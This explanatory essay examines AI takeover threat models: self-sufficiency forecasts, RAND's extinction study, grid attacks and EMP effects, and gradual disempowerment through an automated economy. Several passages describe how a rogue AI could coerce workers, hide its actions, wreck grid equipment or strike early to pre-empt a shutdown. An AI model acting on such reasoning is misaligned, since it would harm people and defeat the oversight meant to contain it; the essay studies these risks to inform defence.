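In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee gave different forecasts of when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years, and in her newsletter she said it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

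The biggest difference is over how quickly physical technology spreads. Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. Six years earlier, he had written that the robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks they probably needed too much engineering and human maintenance for a business with thin profits. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars work too, but it will take years to build enough to replace most taxis. Lee therefore expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all the necessary human abilities and the production of at least 100 million that are cheap and easy to repair.

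Cotra asks whether people should extrapolate once production of good enough robots starts doubling every year. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. If the total for the year is 50,000 and production then doubles annually, it will pass 10 million a year in 2034. If it quadruples annually, which is close to the recent rate, it will pass 10 million in 2030, soon enough for Cotra's forecast. Lee accepts that manufacturing follows predictable curves once it takes off, but says that doubling the production of robots that break after a week also doubles the repairs. He finds it much harder to predict when robots will become reliable.

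They also disagree about how much very intelligent AI could change. Cotra thinks it might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she doesn't think anyone can call this very unlikely. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop. He points out that although aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, engineers are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Human hands, which heal after a cut, may be similarly hard to imitate.

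Cotra's forecast also assumes that companies automate physical work and software work in parallel. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

Cotra and Lee would both change their minds given certain evidence from the next few years. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy an excellent robotic hand, and to see graphs of how fast robotic hands improve and how many humanoid robots companies make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would move towards Cotra's view if humanoids rapidly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands were still poor.

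Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it means if factories, mines and power stations automate quickly, but mostly with specialised machines and few humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that people still did an essential part of the work. So far, humanoid shipments are growing fast enough to count somewhat against Lee's view, but they don't show that the robots are cheap to repair or useful in industry.

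### Superhuman researchers

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. It defines this roughly as the point where an AI company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

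The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Based on their simpler methods, the superhuman researcher would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

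AI could reach either milestone and still depend on people for physical work. A company that dismissed its researchers would still buy electricity and chips, and people would still repair its buildings. If AI did all white-collar work, electricians, miners and crane operators would still have their jobs.

Faster research also speeds up only part of a physical project. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

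1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose a chip plant takes three years, one for design and planning and two for construction and installation. Even if AI made design and planning instantaneous, the plant would still take two years, so the project would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Superhuman AI researchers could still bring self-sufficiency closer, because robot software and robotic hands are research problems too. If Cotra is right that robots are limited mainly by their software, such AI should make existing robots much more useful within a few years. If the robots remain clumsy and keep breaking, that would be strong evidence for Lee's view. The forecast for 2027 doesn't settle their disagreement, but if it comes true, people may be able to test who is right much sooner than either expected.

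### How many people an AI still needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she suggests tracking how far that number falls. This may be more useful to governments than treating full self-sufficiency as the milestone.

She thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep it running. If the current number is 30 million, about one in every 270 people alive would have to cooperate, compared with about one in 1.6 million if the number fell to 5,000. The people maintaining it might not need specialised skills if the AI directed their work.

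A smaller workforce would also be easier to feed. At 600 grams of dry food per person per day, 30 million workers would eat about 6.6 million tonnes a year, not counting their families, and would need a functioning farm economy. Five thousand would eat about 1,100 tonnes, which would fit in a few grain silos.

While an AI needs tens of millions of workers to maintain it, strikes and refusals could cripple it, and it has a strong reason to keep society working. People would lose much of their power over it if it needed only thousands. Going from thousands to zero matters more for whether the machines could keep running if everyone died.

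Lee agrees that AI could run a society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people were willing to accept it. But he thinks this would take far more people than the thousands Cotra suggests, probably tens of millions. Cotra's version also includes millions of robots, and thousands of people would be enough only if robots had already taken over nearly all the physical work, which is the point she and Lee disagree on.

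### RAND's extinction study

Vermeer, who wrote the RAND paper on stopping a rogue AI, also led a 2025 study of whether AI could kill every human. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* is Vermeer's own account of it. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked at three ways an AI might try:

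- **Nuclear war.** Even all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. They would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
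- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and they last for hundreds or thousands of years.

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to survive without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

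The last requirement complements the suicide argument. AI Impacts argues that an AI would probably stop running if it killed its maintainers, and RAND's team adds that it then probably couldn't finish killing everyone. Greenhouse gases may be an exception, because if people had already produced and released enough of them, the planet would keep heating up even if the AI stopped running.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but is not an absurd possibility, and that someone might create an AI with all four capabilities by accident. Vermeer supports AI safety research but opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself but could cause considerable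 devastation.

Critics of the study reply that a superintelligent AI might find a method that RAND's team didn't consider. They also argue that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later, if at all. Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender.

The comparison makes conquest look too easy, because Germany also had an army in the country, and most AI systems have no soldiers. But the critics are right that control and extinction are separate goals. The German occupiers kept Dutch workers in their jobs and used what they produced. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have the same reason to keep them alive.

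## Whether infrastructure would collapse almost everywhere

An AI that needs people to run its power stations also needs the power stations, so it would have good reason to keep them working. The stations could still fail during a loss of control if people shut them down, armies destroyed them, or automated systems broke them by accident.

### Four grades of collapse

Power cuts happen somewhere every day, and most end within hours. How serious a failure is depends on how far it reaches, how long it lasts and what people need in order to reverse it:

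| Grade | Reach | Duration | What recovery takes | Real case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outage | A region or country | Hours or days | Restarting equipment that still works | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
| Attrition | A country | Months or years | Constant repairs, with parts and power from abroad | Ukraine since 2022 |
| Global outage | Most of the world | Days or weeks | Restarting, with few working neighbours to help | None |
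| Near-total collapse | Almost every industrial region | More than a year | Rebuilding whole industries with no outside supplier | None |

Only the last grade means that infrastructure has collapsed almost everywhere. The main difference is that no region can still make and ship the parts other regions need. If Europe lost all its power but factories in East Asia kept making transformers, Europe would suffer terribly but could rebuild.

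A global power outage could lead to near-total collapse if it lasted too long. Within a few weeks, nuclear plants would run out of diesel for their cooling systems, and the engineers who knew how to restart the grid might have left work to look for food.

### Deliberate attack by a rogue AI

In December 2015 hackers broke into three electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened their circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A rogue AI could try the same attack in many countries at once.

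An AI could also try to wreck equipment. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands that disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it out of step with the grid.

The best evidence of how much damage a grid can take also comes from Ukraine. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW, counts nearly 6,000 Russian attacks on the energy system in four years. Between 1 January and 24 February 2026, Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the grid operator's facilities alone, about 130 a day. Over the winter, attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had when the winter began.

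On 31 January, outages cascaded across seven regions and into Moldova. In Kyiv, about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment blocks lost heating for days at a time. Engineers had to drain the radiators, and when they refilled them, the old pipes often burst.

But the grid as a whole kept working. By mid-March, some days had no electricity restrictions. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has restored nearly half of the power generation Russia wiped out* credits more than 14,000 energy workers with the repairs. OSW notes that drones carry too little explosive to destroy large facilities, and that crews can usually repair the damage within about 12 hours.

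According to the IEA's *Ukraine's energy security*, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity available on demand before 2022, and only 12 after the attacks of spring 2024. It restored 3 gigawatts before the next winter.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy grid have intensified again. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes between September and late November 2026 (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that on 3 November Russia launched 289 drones and 76 missiles, hit energy facilities in ten regions and stopped three power stations belonging to one company. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that most regions had scheduled outages by 4 December, and that the energy minister said Russia was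 striking repair crews.

Ukraine's experience is a serious objection to the idea that an AI could cause a lasting collapse by hacking. To cause one, an attacker has to keep destroying things faster than people repair them. Missiles have not brought down Ukraine's grid in more than four years, and opening breakers by hacking does far less harm than missiles do.

But Ukraine has had help from other countries. In the winter of 2025–26 it imported about a fifth of its electricity from its neighbours. In January its energy companies had no spare power transformers left, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026), an appeal that a Finnish chamber of commerce passed on. In a worldwide attack, no country would have neighbours to import from or anyone to send transformers. However, the AI would still need weapons on several continents, or a way to destroy heavy equipment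 there through software.

### People's own countermeasures

People might also cause a collapse themselves. If governments decided that a rogue AI was about to disempower humanity, they might shut down power and industry over a wide area. This is the most drastic of Gruetzemacher's classes of containment. Restarting would be harder than after an ordinary blackout, because engineers would have to check that the AI wasn't still in the control systems before reconnecting them. Meanwhile, people would be using up the remaining food, diesel and medicine.

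A planned shutdown is, however, the least damaging way to lose a grid, because operators can choose the order in which things stop, keep a few stations running for water and nuclear cooling, and leave the transformers undamaged. It would cause near-total collapse only if almost every government cut the power and kept it off for months while its people went hungry. Many would refuse or turn it back on early. A country that kept its power on might give the AI somewhere to keep running, but it could also help other countries restart their grids.

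Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for a shutdown by making food and medicine supplies more resilient and building spare capacity into power systems. Leaders would then expect a shutdown to do less harm, so they would be more willing to order one. These preparations also make a shutdown less likely to become a permanent collapse.

### War and the question of who attacked

A rogue AI could accidentally start a war if one country blamed another for the AI's attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND tested how American officials might respond to such an attack. A total of 50 players, including current and former officials, RAND analysts and outside researchers, acted as the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions.

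In the first turn, someone attacks driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, are taking over factories, and don't communicate with anyone.

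The question of who was responsible divided the players because each suspect called for a response incompatible with the others. If China had done it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, but the United States could hardly seek close cooperation with China while preparing to fight it.

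Players agreed on some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. In every session they wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they doubted that the government knew which ones to shut down or how.

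After learning about the AI, players in all four sessions wanted to counterattack. Their options ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the sessions that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

The exercises show a plausible way for an AI attack to turn into a conflict between nuclear powers, because people would have to make decisions before they knew who the enemy was. Fifty people in two-hour discussions can't show how likely a war would be, and RAND's scenario assumed that the AI had already escaped and spread.

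A nuclear war could destroy infrastructure across much of the northern hemisphere, but probably not everywhere, because most of the likely targets are in North America, Europe, Russia and East Asia. Brazil, for instance, gets more than half of its electricity from dams and makes large transformers. It would lose imported chips and many medicines, and smoke from burning cities might ruin harvests, but its working dams and factories would be a starting point for rebuilding.

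### How much damage a pulse would do

Both a nuclear war and a desperate attempt to stop a rogue AI could involve nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere. Experts disagree about what the resulting electromagnetic pulse would do to a power grid, especially the last and slowest part of the pulse. This part lasts for minutes and drives currents through long power lines into transformers, which can overheat. Engineers measure its strength in volts per kilometre.

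*Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2018), by the EMP Commission, which the US Congress created, warns that a nationwide blackout "could plausibly last a year or longer". It recommends that utilities protect equipment against fields of 85 volts per kilometre. Utility Dive reports that the Commission told Congress in 2017 that a North Korean pulse attack could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year, mostly because people would lose everything that depends on electricity.

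In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works for power companies, reached a much milder conclusion. It expected an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) to damage electronics and possibly cause a regional collapse, but not a national blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

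EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) repeated part of the study with more data. The researchers simulated one explosion at a time above 11 places in the United States, calculated the currents in each transformer, and used 89 models to estimate how hot it would get. They used two descriptions of the pulse:

- With a peak of 50 volts per kilometre, based on figures from the Department of Energy and the Commission, 8 transformers were at risk in the worst case.
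- With a peak of 35 volts per kilometre, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 49 were at risk.

The weaker pulse put more transformers at risk because it covered a much larger area and changed direction over time. So the peak field, the focus of most public debate, may matter less than how large an area the pulse covers and how its direction changes.

*Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid*, a 2019 rebuttal by the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, criticises EPRI for assuming a single weapon and a field much weaker than the Commission's. The Los Alamos peak is 41% of the Commission's 85 volts per kilometre. An attacker with several warheads could set off more than one. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* acknowledges that EPRI had so far studied only the transmission system. A pulse would also hit power stations,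 gas, water and telecommunications.

The two sides may disagree less about how many transformers would be damaged than about how the damage would affect the grid. Peter Pry, who worked for the Commission, told Congress that losing as few as nine of America's 2,000 or so largest transformers could cause a blackout of months or years. In EPRI's worst case, 49 are at risk, but its 2022 study didn't examine how losing them would affect the grid. Losing nine transformers at the most important substations could do more harm than losing 49 scattered around the country, because operators might be able to route power around the scattered losses.

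Pry estimated that one of these transformers takes about 18 months to make and that the world's factories made about 200 a year. At that rate, replacing 49 would take a quarter of a year's production, which is slow but manageable. Replacing 1,000 would take five years of world production, assuming the factories still had power. EPRI thinks one explosion is unlikely to destroy hundreds at once.

A year-long blackout across the United States therefore looks unlikely after a single burst but harder to rule out after several. Near-total collapse would require pulses over most of the industrial world, which Vermeer's calculation for RAND suggests would take well over a hundred warheads. The Commission warns that a pulse could damage small solar and backup systems, which would otherwise keep running longest without a grid.

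### Cascades between automated systems

A large infrastructure failure can happen without an attack. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other too quickly for people to step in. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies this to AI agents, which act fast and unpredictably and which companies are adding to already complicated systems. Jackson expects frequent accidents, some costing billions of dollars, but considers the examples researchers have worked out far smaller than a national catastrophe.

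For an accident to cause near-total collapse, many separate systems would have to fail together. Suppose the world had ten large grids, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing in the same year would be:

0.01¹⁰ = 1 in 100 billion billion

If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single fault that affected all ten, that fault would account for almost all of the risk. The risk therefore depends mainly on what the systems have in common.

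#### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, banks went offline and hospitals cancelled appointments, because many CrowdStrike customers run essential services. Data Center Dynamics' *CrowdStrike IT outage brought down 8.5 million Windows devices* compares the outage with WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that hit about 300,000 computers.

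Many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction. Someone had to apply it by hand on each machine unless the organisation could automate the work (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). Even so, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows software was running again within a week.

A similar fault in every Windows computer would be far worse, but still reversible. Repairing a billion computers at 15 minutes each would take 250 million hours, or 50 hours each for five million people. They would need electricity, instructions and the keys to encrypted disks, which some organisations keep on servers that might also have crashed. But the hardware would still work, so a software failure alone would probably cause at most a global outage.

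#### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their electricity. The cause was excess voltage, which had never brought down a European grid before. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, traces the last seconds:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnected around Granada |
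| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected around Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

The first three losses add up to about 2,000 megawatts. Spain was using about 25,000 megawatts at the time, according to Power Magazine, so the grid began to break away after losing power stations that supplied only about 8% of demand.

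Generators can help hold the voltage down as well as supply power. Many Spanish solar and wind farms didn't adjust how much they helped as the voltage changed, and some conventional power stations helped less than they should have. When the voltage got too high, protective equipment disconnected generators. Those generators could then no longer hold the voltage down, so it rose further. Spain's upper voltage limit was also unusually close to the level at which generators disconnect.

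The automatic defences responded as usual by cutting off customers, which works when a grid has too little power but does not fix excess voltage. Operators had other equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand. Only about 58% of it was connected by 12:32, so more automation might have helped.

The cascade barely spread beyond the Iberian peninsula. A small part of France lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe had no significant disruption. Engineers used hydroelectric stations and power from France and Morocco to begin restarting the grid, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025). By 07:00 the next morning, they had restored supply to 99.95% of Spain's demand, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

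In both accidents, a small failure in a shared component spread widely, but most of the equipment survived and working systems elsewhere helped with the recovery. A cascade would have to cross many more boundaries to cause a global outage, and would then have to destroy equipment or prevent repairs for months. This could happen if the same AI model comes to run most of the world's grids, factories and telecommunications. A fault in that model could then affect all of them at once, including the systems people would use to organise repairs.

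### Losing the skills to run things by hand

If people forgot how to run infrastructure without AI, failures could last longer, though the lost skills wouldn't cause a failure by themselves. Ukraine recovered quickly from the 2015 hack of its power grid because crews could still operate substations manually. In a more automated grid, the switches might work only through software, and the people who knew how to operate them by hand might have retired.

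There is some early evidence that relying on AI weakens skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the drop may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients. It also covered only one medical procedure over a few months, so it is weak evidence about whether people would lose the ability to run a power grid.

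Engineers can also relearn lost skills from manuals, simulators and retired colleagues, and companies could require regular practice, as airlines do for emergencies. The danger is greatest where nobody has practised a job for decades and the equipment no longer has manual controls. If AI came to run most of the world's infrastructure, a failure in 2060 might be much harder to reverse than the same failure today. But this dependence would build slowly and visibly, so governments would have years to respond.

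### Would an AI want a collapse?

The argument that an AI would destroy itself by killing all humans also applies to infrastructure. A rogue AI that runs on data centres, networks and power stations has a reason to keep them working. If it needs human workers, it also has a reason to preserve the systems that feed them. If this is right, infrastructure is more likely to collapse through conflict, error or human countermeasures than because the AI planned it.

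That seems largely correct for an AI that has long-term goals and depends on the global economy. It is weaker in several other cases:

- An AI with its own power and spare parts could sacrifice the rest of the grid, especially if it expected people to use the grid against it.
- An AI pursuing a short-term task might damage a system without considering whether it would need that system later.
- Two rogue AIs, or an AI and a government, might each try to deny infrastructure to the other.

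In the last case, a conflict could destroy infrastructure that every side wants to keep. Russia and Ukraine both have reasons to avoid a meltdown at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, yet the war has repeatedly left it without grid power. An AI trying to protect its electricity supply might seize a power station's controls, and people might then bomb it.

Gruetzemacher suggests that being prepared for a shutdown could deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. But preparation could also give the AI more reason to attack early if it expected the shutdown soon. The deterrent would work best if people could cut off the AI without needing access to anything it controlled.

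The incentive argument also counts against the prediction that rogue machines will rule a ruined world. The better an AI is at planning, the less likely it is to cause near-total collapse before it can survive one. An AI that causes collapse by mistake would probably stop working along with the infrastructure.

### Food and recovery without industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit, studies how people could survive if electricity and industry failed around the world. Farming depends on both for fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and irrigation.

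Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, used a statistical model of how crop yields vary with these industrial inputs. They estimated that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and would be 35% to 48% below normal once those stocks ran out. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

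Even if the grain harvest fell by 35% to 48%, it could still supply between 83% and 104% of the calories everyone needs, provided that people fed none of it to animals and wasted nothing. The world harvests about 2.9 billion tonnes of grain a year, which contain about 10.2 million billion kilocalories at 3,500 per kilogram. Feeding 8.3 billion people 2,100 kilocalories a day takes about 6.4 million billion a year.

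Distributing food would be a much bigger problem. Cities depend on trucks, trains, ships and refrigeration, and many people live far from the farms that feed them. The yield model doesn't include failed transport, fighting over food or farmers leaving their land. It also estimates losses by comparing today's farms, nearly all of which can still buy seed and tools from a working economy. Actual losses could therefore be much higher.

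ALLFED's researchers have suggested preparations such as shortwave radios to coordinate relief, plans for making simple ploughs that animals can pull, and devices that let engines run on gas made from wood. Hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on wood gas during the Second World War. These ideas could save many lives, but nobody has tested them together across a whole country.

Estimates of whether civilisation would recover are much less certain. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry compared to artificial general intelligence safety* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses two models that include the chance of permanent damage to humanity's future. It estimates whether, after $30 million of spending, another dollar on preparing for industrial collapse would do more long-term good than one spent on AI safety. The result depends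 heavily on whose guesses go into the model. The model that drew partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference gave 88% confidence that preparing for collapse would do more good, while the one that used a single researcher's estimates gave about 50%.

Luisa Rodriguez, who researches global catastrophes, argued in a 2020 essay that even a collapse that killed most people would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction, because survivors would be spread across many places, with stored food, tools and land to farm. The population could still take centuries or millennia to recover. If 1% of today's population survived, those 83 million people would take about 460 years to reach 8.3 billion again at 1% annual growth, or about 4,600 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the growth rate before industrialisation.

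Survivors would have advantages that earlier societies lacked, including textbooks, productive crops and huge amounts of refined metal. But they would have less of the easily accessible coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution. Charcoal and hydroelectric power could replace some of these fuels, but nobody knows whether a society could industrialise fully that way, since none has done it. Past collapses are a limited guide, because they were regional and people elsewhere kept their skills and trade.

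Most research on recovery considers disasters such as solar storms and pandemics, which end on their own. After a loss of control, rebuilding the power supply and networks might also restart the AI.

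## How a working machine economy could displace people

If a machine economy gradually grows out of the human one without any collapse, people could lose their place in it even while it looks extremely successful.

### Domination as a matter of degree

Machine domination can be measured by the share of the world's energy, land and materials that machines use for their own upkeep and growth, and by the share of important decisions that AI systems make with nobody able to overrule them. Energy that a data centre uses to answer people's questions doesn't count, because it serves people. These shares are close to zero today. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and nearly all of that served people or companies that people own.

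Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. They also separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Some invented figures for energy show the difference:

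| | World energy use | Machines' share | Left for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 20 terawatts | About 0% | 20 terawatts |
| Relative disempowerment | 200 terawatts | 80% | 40 terawatts |
| Absolute disempowerment | 200 terawatts | 95% | 10 terawatts |

If energy production grew tenfold and machines took 80% of it, they would clearly dominate, yet people would have twice as much energy as they do now. The supply of land, however, is fixed. Farms cover about a third of the Earth's land, and if machines took half of that farmland, people would be short of food however fast the economy was growing.

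### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a route to this outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It needs no hostile AI and no plan:

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers. It works so well that firms let it direct their staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind.
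2. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade mostly with each other, because they close deals faster than firms that wait for people. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them.
3. Together these firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years they retire nearly all their workers on generous terms.
4. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show the harm to consumers that antitrust law looks for.
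5. People realise that the firms' goals don't include human survival, but can no longer stop them.
6. The firms produce less and less for people, and gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The process becomes irreversible before the fifth step, once the firms' facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs to shut down. In one version of the story, governments could stop the web of companies only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

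Critch varies the details, so software might replace engineers before managers, or banks might automate instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. Closing one company or fixing one AI system would therefore achieve little, and countries with strict rules would lose business to countries without them.

Running out of oxygen is the least plausible part of the scenario. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning all known reserves of fossil fuels would use well under 1% of it. Losing farmland is a more realistic worry. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots become the world's main producers and consumers, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve.

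Solar panels already bring in more money per hectare than grain does. A hectare with half a megawatt of panels, averaging a fifth of their rated output, generates:

0.5 × 0.2 × 8,760 hours = 876 megawatt-hours a year

A hectare of solar panels earns about $26,000 a year if its electricity sells for $30 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of grain yields about four tonnes, worth perhaps $900. Panels cost far more than seed, so the gap in profit is much smaller than the gap in revenue, but farmland is safe from conversion to solar mainly because people want a limited amount of electricity. Solar farms on less than 1% of the world's farmland could generate all the electricity people use now.

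Machines that kept multiplying would keep needing more land. Four tonnes of grain can feed about 18 people for a year. To match the $26,000 a year that machines could pay for the same land, each of those people would have to spend more than $1,400 a year on grain alone. Several hundred million people now live on less than that. Machines would probably build in deserts first, though, because the sun is stronger and land is cheap there. People would go hungry only if the machines' demand for land outgrew the deserts or human incomes collapsed.

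Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand the Earth over to AI and die out as a result, most likely beginning in the 2030s. This is a personal judgement, and it is far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast of a 5% chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2050, even though that forecast assumes rapid AI progress.

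### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because they can't work without people. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly hire people to make things that people want. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers need.

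Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used drones for policing would have much less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less attentive to their citizens.

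Culture, too, has always needed people to spread its ideas, so a belief that killed most of its followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief after it had ruined the people who held it.

These changes reinforce each other. A government might replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from automation could also use some of their gains to lobby for more automation.

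Kulveit and colleagues leave the question of where the point of no return lies to future research. That point could be hard to notice, because elections would continue and the economy might be booming while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out.

The comparison with oil states supports the argument but also shows its limits. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. That suggests governments can keep serving people they don't strictly need, at least for decades. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the country.

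In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the paper includes only feedbacks that make things worse. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing can organise, strike, vote and riot. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

Any forecast that simply extends current trends can fairly be criticized for ignoring the possibility that people would resist. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think competition between companies and countries would defeat it, and they offer little evidence about how strong the resistance would be. Resistance could also turn into a war that prevented a machine economy only by wrecking the infrastructure.

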